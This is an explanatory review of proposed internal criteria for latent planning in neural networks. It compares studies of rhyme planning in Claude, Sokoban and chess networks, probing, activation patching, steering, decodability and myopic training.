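# Internal representation of future goals as a criterion for planning in neural networks

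## What would it mean to define planning by what happens inside a system?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing present actions for the sake of something several steps ahead. Programmers have written software that plans since about 1961, and the planning procedure is visible in its code. Whether a neural network plans is an open question, because it learns its procedure from examples or rewards instead of having it written by programmers. A network that plays strong chess or finishes a rhyme may do so with or without planning. Some researchers propose to decide by examining the network's internal computation. On their view, a network plans if it represents something it has yet to reach or produce, and if that representation shapes the steps leading there.

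Two imaginary robots show why such a criterion might be useful. Each walks one mile north every day across an ice sheet. The first stores the position of the North Pole, compares it with its own position, and walks in the direction that brings it closer. The second only follows a rule to find north and walk a mile. On open ice, they take the same route. If a crevasse blocked the way, the first robot could work out a detour that begins by heading south, while the second robot's rule would never make it turn around. But even when there is no crevasse, the robots differ in what they compute before setting off.

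Under a behavioural criterion, a system plans if it solves problems that need foresight. An internal criterion depends instead on the system's computation, so it distinguishes between the robots even on open ice, where their behaviour gives no reason to.

### The classical picture

Most of the vocabulary comes from an older field that studies planning as a formal problem. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Classical Planning* (2010) defines such a problem by an initial state, the actions available in each state, the result of each action and a goal test. A state is a list of the facts that hold. An action has preconditions, which say when an agent can perform it, and effects, which are facts it makes true (ADD) and facts it makes false (DEL). The result of action *a* in state *s* is then

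RESULT(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*)

or in words: take the current facts, strike out the ones the action makes false, and put in the ones it makes true.

The chapter's example has three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only a block that is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Three moves solve the problem:

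| Move | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | C is on the table; A is clear | C is on A |
| B from the table onto C | B is on C | B is on the table; C is clear |
| A from the table onto B | A is on B | A is on the table; B is clear |

The first move achieves neither half of the goal. The arm could instead start by putting B onto C, which achieves half of the goal but leaves A at the bottom of the pile, so the arm would have to undo the move to get A out. The first move is right only because of the moves that follow it. *Deterministic Planning*, a chapter in Poole and Mackworth's textbook, explains more generally that what an agent should do now depends on what it will do later, since it rarely reaches a goal in one step.

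In this tradition, a goal state is any state that passes the goal test. With three blocks, only one arrangement passes. If there is a fourth block that the goal does not mention, several arrangements pass, because the fourth block can be anywhere that leaves A on B and B on C. A planner can search forward from the initial state, trying actions until some state passes the test, or backward from the goal. Searching backward here, it would find that moving A onto B has to come last, since B cannot move once A is on it, so B must be moved onto C before then.

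### Judging by success

The classical picture specifies the problem and what counts as a solution, but not how a system arrives at one, so it is easy to turn into a test of behaviour. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) described block-stacking and delivery problems to language models in plain English, gave a worked example, and had a program check whether the model's list of actions reached the goal. They also prepared versions with misleading or random names in place of the real ones, to make it harder for a model to rely on familiar words. The models of that time, up to GPT-4, did poorly.

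That result is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) set 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every name was replaced with a random string. By the behavioural criterion, then, the best language models plan. But these scores do not show where the planning happens. The models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Gemini's case, so much of the work may take place in the text. Internal criteria are meant to detect latent planning, which takes place in the network's own computation and leaves no written plan.

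In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) deliberately defined planning by behaviour, an approach they called "behaviourist". They named three signs of planning: a system copes with new layouts, learns from relatively little data, and performs better with extra time to compute. They trained a network on several puzzles, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network produced no text and had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but it showed all three signs. They also asked how to classify a network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, and whether a definition of planning should exclude it because of how it works inside.

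### Judging by the computation

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design and thought the behavioural evidence only partly answered the question of whether it plans. Good play, and even the gain from extra thinking time, might come from some other mechanism that happens to look like planning in that environment. In chess, for example, a knight fork is a usually strong move in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A player can choose the same fork by working out which capture will follow or by recognising the pattern on the board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, use the fork as an example of a heuristic, a rule of thumb that needs only the current position.

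Failure is just as hard to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that keeps missing a goal may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it. They had a language model move through small mazes towards a marked square, and in some mazes they left a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its misdirected steps went towards it. Its moves alone don't show whether it was pursuing the key or was just bad at the maze in a way that keys made worse, which is one reason Arghal and colleagues also looked at its internal states. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) raises the related possibility that a chess network's look-ahead may run normally but be overridden in the move it plays, in which case a test of behaviour would miss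 the planning.

If planning is a mechanism, a claim that a network plans is a claim about what causes what inside it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore accept only causal evidence of planning, and they set their own conditions for what the internal representation must cause.

### What the internal state might stand for

Internal criteria refer to a state inside the network that represents something in the future, which could be an output, a state of the world, or a goal. Suppose a language model is solving the three-block problem and is about to write its first move. It might already represent the letter "B", an output it will write in its second move. It might represent a future state of the world, such as the table after the first move, with all three blocks side by side. Or it might represent the finished tower as its goal and choose its moves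 by whether they lead there.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model that recites a memorised solution could represent its next few words and nothing about blocks. A weather model represents future states of the world but works toward none of them. Researchers usually check a representation of an output or a future state against what later happened. That check does not work for an end, because an end may never come about, as when a system works toward a tower it fails to finish.

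The main studies in this debate concern different items on this list. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often represents a candidate rhyme word, a future output, before it starts a line of verse, and writes the line to fit. Bush and colleagues report that their Sokoban network represents, square by square, where it will step and which way it will push boxes, and that it acts on these representations. The steps are its own future outputs, while the box movements are changes in the world. Jenner and colleagues report that a chess network represents moves from later in the best line of play and relies on these representations when it picks its current move. The later moves are future events on the board, since the network outputs only its current move and the opponent plays before its next one.

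It is less clear that any of the three isolates an end. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as working backward from "goal states", but they don't use the phrase in its classical sense. In that sense, the poem's goal would be a test such as "the last word rhymes with 'grab it' and the line makes sense". Both "rabbit" and "habit" pass, so the planned word is one way of meeting the goal. Arghal and colleagues come closer in name, since they recovered the location of the goal square from the model's internal states. But the prompt gives that location, and a system can represent the position of a marked square without heading for it.

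### Looking inside a network

All these networks compute in layers. The input enters as lists of numbers, each layer turns those lists into new ones, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers at a given layer and position are the network's activations there. A position is a token of text in a language model, one of the 64 squares in the chess network, and a square of the puzzle grid in the Sokoban network.

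Language models and the chess network share a design called the transformer. Each layer of a transformer adds two things to the numbers at a position. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes what is already at that one. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, write the step for position *i* and layer *ℓ* as

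*x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*ℓ*</sup> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*ℓ*−1</sup> + attn<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*ℓ*</sup> + *m*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*ℓ*</sup>

where *x* stands for the activations, attn for what the attention heads add and *m* for what the MLP adds. From the last layer a language model computes a probability for every token it knows. One token joins the text, and the model repeats the process to get the next. This is why people often assume that a language model cannot plan. But its attention heads can read from any earlier position, so activations at the line break before a verse remain available while the model writes every word of that verse.

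The chess network takes in one position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers, so it has no such sequence of outputs. The full chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, adds a conventional search program. Jenner and colleagues left that program out, so any look-ahead they found had to happen within the layers. The Sokoban network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so a plan could persist and change during play.

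Researchers read activations in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the activations. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 adjustable numbers. Each probe used the activations at one square to predict, for example, whether a box would leave that square and in which direction. Men and colleagues, who studied block-stacking in two older language models, trained one set of probes to recover where the blocks stand now and another to recover which blocks the model will name in later steps. The other way is to look for features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second model to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a much larger set of units, few of them active at once. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate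 it most. Lindsey and colleagues worked with 30 million features, including some for the word "rabbit".

To test whether a network uses the information they have read from its activations, researchers change those activations. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, such as a chess position and a copy with one piece moved. They then rerun the first input, replacing the activations at one square and layer with those from the altered copy. If the network's choice of move changes, those activations carried information that the choice depended on. In steering, researchers add or subtract a chosen direction in the activations while the network runs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the rhyme study, describes removing the "rabbit" part of Claude's internal state, or adding "green", and then letting Claude write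 the line. Patching inserts values that the network computed for a real input, but steering can use other values. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, set some features to five times their usual strength.

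## What do the proposed internal criteria require?

In 2025 and 2026, four groups of researchers proposed criteria for planning inside a language model. All four look for an internal state that carries information about a word the model has not yet written, but they disagree about what else to require. The loosest criterion requires only that the state exist, while the strictest requires it to cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

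A rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good test case because all four groups cite the experiment that produced it. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

### Holding information about the target

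*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, a model creates a representation at one position that encodes properties of a target at a later one. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the words in between. The planning is implicit (another name for latent) if the representation is in the activations, and explicit if the model writes it out, for example in reasoning before its answer.

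Taken alone, this notion of forward planning doesn't require an encoding to affect later output. If Claude's activations at the line break encode "rabbit", or only the sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab it", then Claude counts as having planned forward, even if nothing it writes later depends on that encoding. Hanna and Ameisen, who accept only causal evidence, give the counterexample of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the future numbers from the model's activations, but the model doesn't need to plan to continue the sequence.

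Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, add a comparison between positions. The activations *h*<sub>*ℓ*,*i*</sub> at layer *ℓ* and position *i*, counted from the line break at position 0, contain a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the rhyme word from them substantially better than from the activations at other positions. In the carrot couplet, a probe would have to do substantially better at the line break than at "His" or "hunger". The counting model would probably fail, since its next few numbers are about as easy to predict from one position as from another. Just before the end of the line, the model is about to write the rhyme word, so a probe should find it there too. The comparison therefore only makes sense against positions earlier in the line.

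Ma and Rui don't treat an internal representation of a future goal as proof of planning. The representation at the line break might encode the rhyme simply because the model attends to the end of the first line, even if the model never uses that information.

### Causing the target

To test whether the model uses it, Ma and Rui define a "causally active planning site". They use activation patching to replace *h*<sub>*ℓ*,*i*</sub> with its value from a prompt with a different rhyme. The position qualifies if the output shifts substantially toward that rhyme. For the carrot couplet, the second prompt might have a first line that ends in "night". If Claude received the line-break activations from that prompt and then ended its own line with "light", the line break would qualify. Ma and Rui give no figure for "substantially" in either definition.

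This test does not depend on the words in between. In the experiments, the prompt also supplies the opening of the second line. One prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and begins the second with "and hoped that". With activations swapped in from a prompt that had "fear" in place of "fright", the model finished the line with "someone would appear". The new activations may well have influenced "someone would", but the model would have passed the test even if they hadn't.

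The definition also covers the last word of the first line, where it is easy to satisfy. In the earliest layers, the activations at that position hold little beyond the word itself, so swapping them is close to editing the prompt. A model that generated its line without planning ahead, and attended to "fright" only when it reached the rhyming word, would still have a causally active planning site there. A site at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no rhyme of its own. Ma and Rui are mainly interested in whether control over the rhyme moves to that position.

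Hanna and Ameisen set a similar causal requirement but add a minimum distance. For an input of *n* tokens, a representation of a target *t* must cause the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* > 1, so the target must come after the next token. They call this forward planning. Maar and colleagues use the same term for a representation that need not cause anything.

### Changing the words in between

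*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) starts by distinguishing planning from improvisation. When writing a rhyming line, a model that improvises looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. A model that plans has already chosen a rhyme word, such as "rabbit", and that choice affects the words it writes before it.

The paper's definition applies to single features. Suppose a model is about to write the token *y*<sub>*n*</sub> and will later write *y*<sub>*m*</sub>, the possible target. To meet the definition, a feature that is active at some position before *y*<sub>*n*</sub> must first be a "future-token encoding" of *y*<sub>*m*</sub>. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token, ranks the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The feature encodes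 *y*<sub>*m*</sub> if *y*<sub>*m*</sub> is among the top *K*, with *K* set to 10 in the worked examples.

The feature must also have "precursor influence". The researchers subtract the feature at that early position and let the model write the text again. Doing so has to

1. change the next token, *y*<sub>*n*</sub>;
2. change at least one token between *y*<sub>*n*</sub> and *y*<sub>*m*</sub>;
3. remove *y*<sub>*m*</sub> from the output.

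If a feature meets both requirements, the model is planning for *y*<sub>*m*</sub> while it predicts *y*<sub>*n*</sub>. Nainani and colleagues sort features into four classes on this basis:

- Planning: the feature encodes a target that is absent from the prompt, and has precursor influence on it.
- Improvisation: the feature encodes a later token, but affects the output only at the position just before that token.
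- Neither: the feature encodes no later token. It may still matter to the text, for instance by keeping the grammar or formatting in order.
- Can't say: the target already appears in the prompt, so the feature may only reflect what the model has read, or else the steering reduces the output to nonsense.

In the carrot couplet, whether the "rabbit" features pass depends on which token counts as the next one. Suppressing them did not change the words "His hunger was", so they fail when Claude is about to write "His". When Claude is about to write "like", they pass if "rabbit" ranks among their top tokens, because suppressing them changes "like" to "a", changes the words after it, and removes "rabbit". Claude would therefore count as planning for "rabbit" in the middle of the line but not at its start, even though the features were already active at the line break.

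This odd result follows from Nainani and colleagues' stated working assumption that if a model is planning for a target, the computation behind its next token will include features related to that target. They also say that their definitions are not meant to be exhaustive. The assumption lets them test only the features that account for the next token, since a model has far too many combinations of feature, layer and position to steer one by one.

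A feature can also change the middle of a line without helping to set up its ending. Suppose suppressing the "rabbit" features had produced a line about the weather. All three changes would have occurred, but they would not show that "like a starving" was there to lead up to "rabbit", because the features might only have kept the line about animals.

### Preparing for the target

Hanna and Ameisen address this with a condition they call backward planning. The representation of *t* must also cause the model to output a context that *t* fits. Their simplest example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", a model must first write "an" rather than "a". If its representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an", it has planned backward. They contrast this with a story in which a model introduced "a small, curious fox". Many other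 animals can be small and curious, so those words are poor evidence that the model was preparing for a fox.

The same representation must help to cause both the target and the context before it. An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025), states this requirement explicitly and calls the definition "stringent".

Licensing is hard to measure because most contexts fit many words. For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen steer the model toward a new rhyme at the end of the first line and let it write a second line. They remove the last word from this second line and from the one the model wrote without steering, then have the model finish both while steering it toward the new rhyme again. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should produce the rhyme more often when finishing that line than when finishing the original.

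"Successful" planning, as Maar and colleagues define it, comes close to this. The representation must help cause the target, and the words the model generates with its help must make the target more likely. To test the effect of those words, they remove the first line of the couplet and the final word of the second. In one example, the model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They give it only "And stood for years, enduring every" and check whether it again ends the line with an "-ick" word. If the model does this more often for lines written for that rhyme than for lines written for other rhymes, the words in those lines must be making the rhyme more likely.

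The two tests can disagree about the same line. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so they can detect even a slight lean toward the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering, so the model is already pushed toward the new rhyme before the second line's words have any effect, and a small amount of preparation might make no visible difference.

### The carrot couplet under each criterion

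The table runs from the least demanding criterion to the most demanding.

| Criterion | What would count as a pass |
|---|---|
| Forward planning, Maar and colleagues | Claude's activations at the line break encode "rabbit" or its rhyme. |
| Planning-compatible representation, Ma and Rui | A probe predicts the rhyme word much better from the line break than from the next few words. |
| Causally active planning site, Ma and Rui | With line-break activations from a couplet on another rhyme, Claude tends to end its line on that rhyme. |
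| Planning, Nainani and colleagues | A feature has "rabbit" among its top tokens, and subtracting it changes the next word, changes at least one word after that, and removes "rabbit". |
| Successful planning, Maar and colleagues | The representation helps to cause "rabbit" or another word with its rhyme, and also produces words, such as "like a starving", that make this ending more likely. |
| Latent planning, Hanna and Ameisen | The "rabbit" representation causes "rabbit", and also causes words, such as "like a starving", that license it. |

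The criteria in the last two rows are about equally demanding. Licensing is perhaps stricter, since a phrase can raise a word's probability a little without doing much to accommodate the word.

The definition from Nainani and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into a single ranking of the criteria by strictness. A feature that changed the middle of the line without preparing for its end would meet their definition but not Hanna and Ameisen's. The "an accountant" example meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition but not Nainani and colleagues'. When "an" is the next token, no token lies between it and "accountant", so the second of the three required changes cannot happen. An appendix to the Nainani paper says the criteria work at any distance of one token or more, but the definition as written needs at least two.

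### An answer that the model has early

Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show what their licensing condition excludes. If a model already represents "Austin" when it reaches the word "Texas", and deleting that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the model has planned forward in their sense. But a model can predict "is" without knowing the answer, so the "Austin" representation is unlikely to cause "is". If it doesn't, the model has not planned backward.

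Some of the looser criteria would count the sentence as planning. Forward planning, as Maar and colleagues define it, requires only that the model's activations encode a later word, and here they do. Ma and Rui wrote their definitions for rhymes, but the causal one extends easily to facts. If activations from a prompt about France replaced those at "Texas", the model would presumably write "Paris", so "Texas" would count as a causally active planning site. It is unclear whether the sentence meets Ma and Rui's definition of a planning-compatible representation, because the only position between "Texas" and the answer is "is", where the model is about to write the answer anyway.

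The sentence fails at the first of Nainani and colleagues' three changes, since the next token is still "is". It doesn't fit their description of improvisation either, in which a feature is supposed to matter only just before the target, because suppressing "Austin" at "Texas" removes the answer. Their procedure would still label it improvisation, as it would any feature that affects the target without precursor influence. The class therefore includes cases in which a model represents its answer early but outputs it only at the right place in the sentence.

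The example also shows why the middle words have to come from the representation. The definition from Maar and colleagues excludes this sentence because the model did not use its representation of "Austin" to produce "is". But "is" makes "Austin" more likely than "has" would, so a test that checked only whether the middle word makes the target more likely would count the sentence as planning.

Whether this exclusion is right depends on the question being asked. The licensing condition matters if the question is whether the answer influenced the steps leading to it, but a causal effect on the answer is enough if the question is only whether the model had settled on its answer before writing it.

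### What the definitions leave open

The criteria differ on whether the target can be a class of words. Nainani and colleagues require a particular token. Hanna and Ameisen allow a "token or concept", and in couplets they test features for rhyming sounds. Maar and colleagues usually take the target to be a rhyme family, the set of all words that rhyme with one another. Suppose Claude had stored only a sound at the line break and had picked "rabbit" over "habit" at the last moment. Maar and colleagues could still count this as successful planning if the middle of the line led toward the rhyme. It might well fail the definition from Nainani and colleagues, because the top tokens of a feature for a sound need not include "rabbit".

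Classical planning supports the broader view. Several states may pass its goal test, so a rhyme family can be a target just as a single word can. But the sound is already in the prompt, at the end of "grab it", so an internal state that encodes it may reflect what the model has read rather than a decision about what to write. Nainani and colleagues classify targets that appear in the prompt as "can't say" for this reason, and the same doubt applies to a sound.

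A model also can't easily prepare for a whole rhyme family, since few phrases suit every word in it. In one example, Maar and colleagues steered a model toward words ending in "-ight", and it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" but hardly to "fight". By that point in the line, the model seems to have been preparing for a particular word, although the researchers had steered it only toward a sound.

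The definitions are also vague about how far ahead the target must be. Hanna and Ameisen accept a target two tokens away, as in "an accountant". They consider the objection that a model might treat such a phrase as one long word, so that writing "an" would start the answer and involve no planning. They reply that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", and that "is 1" is clearly not a single word. This answers the objection, but looking ahead one step for grammar is still very different from solving the three-block problem. Neither Maar and colleagues nor Ma and Rui set a minimum distance, but both use couplets, where the target is further away. In Ma and Rui's data, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average.

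No group requires every word leading up to the target to change. Nainani and colleagues come closest when they introduce their idea as an influence on all of those tokens, but their formal definition requires an influence on only the next token and one other. Requiring every word to change would be a mistake, because different plans often share steps. In the three-block problem, any plan that moves block A has to start by clearing block C off it, wherever A is going. "His hunger was" suits both "rabbit" and "habit", so the lack of change in those words is not evidence against planning.

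The definitions also leave out how the model arrived at its target. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three things that a study might establish: that a network holds information about a possible future, that it carries out operations to construct or organise that information, and that the information contributes to its choice. The criteria above cover only the first and third. The couplet could meet every criterion in the table whether Claude tried out several endings and kept the best one or the word "carrot" brought up "rabbit" by association.

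None of these criteria requires a model to weigh alternatives. Features for "habit" were active at the line break along with those for "rabbit", but Claude did not write "habit" without intervention. Hanna and Ameisen, Nainani and colleagues, and Ma and Rui all identify the target by what the model later writes, so a candidate that it considered and dropped would not count. Maar and colleagues treat success separately, which at least allows for a plan that fails. Unchosen candidates are also hard to study because they never appear in the output, so researchers have nothing to check their findings against. Sion encountered a further problem when using a probe to look for such candidates. If a model has only two options, a probe that detects the chosen one also predicts the other by elimination, even if the network never represented that other option as something it might do.

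## Is it enough that a future output can be read from a network's activations?

Under the loosest criterion, a network counts as planning if its activations contain information about something it will produce later. Researchers can test for this without knowing how the network works. They need a decoder that predicts the coming text from the activations, and a baseline for how well that text can be predicted without the activations.

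### What researchers have decoded

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much the activations from one layer at one position reveal about the tokens after the next one. They used GPT-J, an older language model with six billion parameters, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the activations at "in" and inserted them into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether GPT-J would still produce "New York City". The method worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out as much information as possible. They tested predictions up to three tokens beyond the next one, and at best accuracy was just over 48%. For the first of those three tokens, a baseline using only how often one token follows another got 20.1%.

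That baseline is modest. To predict "York", GPT-J received the true token "New" along with the transplanted activations, and it can predict the next token from "New" much better than a table of word pairs can. GPT-J with the same tokens and no transplant would be a harder baseline. The test also covered only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Pal and colleagues did not describe their finding as planning.

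Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, did, and they looked much further ahead. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of the whole response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
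- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a statement's truth correctly

The model counted as planning its response if the probes succeeded. In models of seven and eight billion parameters, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, and the probes beat random guessing on the other four properties. These results also held on prompts from datasets the probes had not been trained on. The probes predicted length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

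But a probe can beat random guessing without finding a plan. A request for an essay calls for a longer reply than a request for a date, so a probe can predict length by detecting the kind of request. A probe given only the text of the prompt would be a fairer comparison. Testing on new datasets doesn't remove the problem, because essays are longer than dates there too. The two properties that concern correctness are unlikely to be planned in any case, since a model that is about to get a medical question wrong does not have the wrong answer as a goal.

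Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, explicitly state this criterion as the "Decodability Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if a decoder can recover information about the paragraph before the model writes it. They had the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 write many short texts and saved its activations at the breaks between paragraphs. One decoder inserted these activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. The other used a trained linear map to predict a numerical summary of the next paragraph from the activations, and a separate program turned that summary into text. They then measured how similar each decoder's text was to the paragraph the model had written.

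| Source of the text | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Empty prompt with the activations inserted | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt with the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Trained map from the activations | 0.55 |
| The model again, with all the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative about the paragraph as its first five tokens. The trained map mostly recovered the subject. It produced a paragraph on at least a related subject in 76% of cases, but one that shared moderately detailed content in only 3%. Decoding an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt worked less well. In a larger model, Gemma 2, the next paragraph's topic was almost undetectable just before the paragraph break and became detectable at the break.

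Llama's prompts included a title and a rough list of topics, so the decoders may have recovered which part of its instructions the model had reached rather than a subject it had chosen itself.

For some purposes, it is enough that a future output can be read from activations. Pochinkov and colleagues hope to monitor models before they write anything, and Dong and colleagues suggest stopping a response early if it is likely to be wrong. A forecast is useful for both, whether or not the network relies on the information behind it. Decodability also has some value as a first test of planning, since a plan held in activations must leave information there, even if a particular decoder misses it. However, many things besides plans also leave information about future outputs.

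### A sequence that needs no plan

Hanna and Ameisen make this point with their model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose it has just written 4. Its activations must carry some information about its place in the sequence, or it could not write 6 next. If *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the current number, then the number *k* steps later is

*y*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*</sub> + 2*k*

A probe for the number ten steps ahead only has to read 4 and add 20. It would be right every time, at any distance, while random guessing would almost always be wrong. By these scores, the counting model would be a better planner than any of the language models above, even though it only adds two to the last number and the probe calculates the later ones.

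The same problem affects real language models. A model that always picks the most probable next token, as the models did in Dong and colleagues' experiments, has only one possible response to each prompt. A probe powerful enough to contain a copy of the model could therefore predict the whole response from the prompt's text alone. Whether a future output counts as decodable thus depends on how much computation the probe is allowed to do.

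Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether one of Dong and colleagues' results reflects information that a model uses. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. A probe predicted which of four common animals would appear from the activations at the prompt's last token. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer, similar to the original finding.

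They then paired prompts that had led to different animals. In each pair, they replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt, in every layer, with those from the second. If these activations had determined the choice of animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tried, and in most cases the animal stayed the same.

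This is good evidence that the probe had found something other than the cause of the choice, although interventions also have limits. Llama 3, the only model that both groups tested, responded more than the others. The swap also left the rest of the prompt in place, so it would have little effect if the model had stored its choice at several positions. It would have just as little effect if the model chose no animal in advance and went back to the first sentence when it needed one. A story that opens beside a pond is likely to include a duck, so a probe can predict the duck by detecting the pond.

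### What control tasks can rule out

A probe can succeed without finding a plan. It may compute the answer itself, as with the counting model, or it may detect information that the network encodes but does not use. For example, some language models encode the upcoming rhyme at a line break but do not use it there.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, warn that probes overestimate what a network holds if they learn to do the task themselves, and that their scores may mean little without a reasonable baseline. Researchers can get a baseline from a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on the same activations but with arbitrary labels. In the animal experiment, they could randomly assign an animal to each possible first word, so that every story beginning with "Once" is labelled "fox" and every story beginning with "Lily" is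 labelled "rabbit". Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which animal. If it predicts them nearly as well as the real animals, its success on the real animals is weak evidence about what the network represents.

Small probes have less capacity to memorise, so it is somewhat reassuring that the probes in Dong and colleagues' study reached their best scores with no more than 128 hidden units.

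The counting model, however, would probably pass a control task. If its activations represent the current number as a quantity, a linear probe can easily add 20 to it but cannot learn a random label for every number. The probe would therefore do far better on the real task than on the control, even though the model isn't planning. Control tasks help rule out the possibility that the probe learned the task itself, but they cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

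### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something now that is useful only for later tokens. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens as well.

Their test depends on how language models learn. During training, a model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and the training procedure changes its weights to reduce its error, or loss, at each one. Because later positions read activations from earlier ones, an error at position *j* can also change what the network computes at an earlier position *i*. Let *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the weights as used at position *i*, and *ℓ*<sub>*j*</sub> the loss at position *j*. Training follows the gradient

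∑<sub>*i*</sub> ∑<sub>*j* ≥ *i*</sub> ∇<sub>*θ*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> *ℓ*<sub>*j*</sub>

where each term gives the effect of the weights at *i* on the loss at *j*. The terms with *j* greater than *i* are the ones that encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed them and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but its training never rewarded it for making them useful later. The extra loss it suffers compared with an ordinary model, the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching helps.

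The first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position *n*, a small transformer receives a random number *x*<sub>*n*</sub> and the result of a weighted coin toss. On tails, it has to output *x*<sub>*n*</sub>. On heads, it has to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is useless at the current position but may be useful at any of the next ten. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it does better to compute each one as its number arrives.

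The ordinary network learned to do this. A linear probe recovered sin(10*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) from its activations after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because *x*<sub>*n*</sub> and sin(10*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) have almost no linear relationship. Pre-caching appeared even when heads came up only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the stored sines were never useful. When heads came up 30% of the time, the ordinary network had a scaled loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

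Ordinary language gave a very different result. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. In a model of this size, breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a second family of models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. Leading models are now far larger, so GPT-2's small gap is a poor guide to how much they pre-cache.

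Pre-caching in the sine task is more like taking notes in a lecture than planning. As in planning, the network does work that is useful only later, but it has no target. It stores a fact about a number it has already received in case the fact is useful at a later position, and its outputs don't affect which numbers come next.

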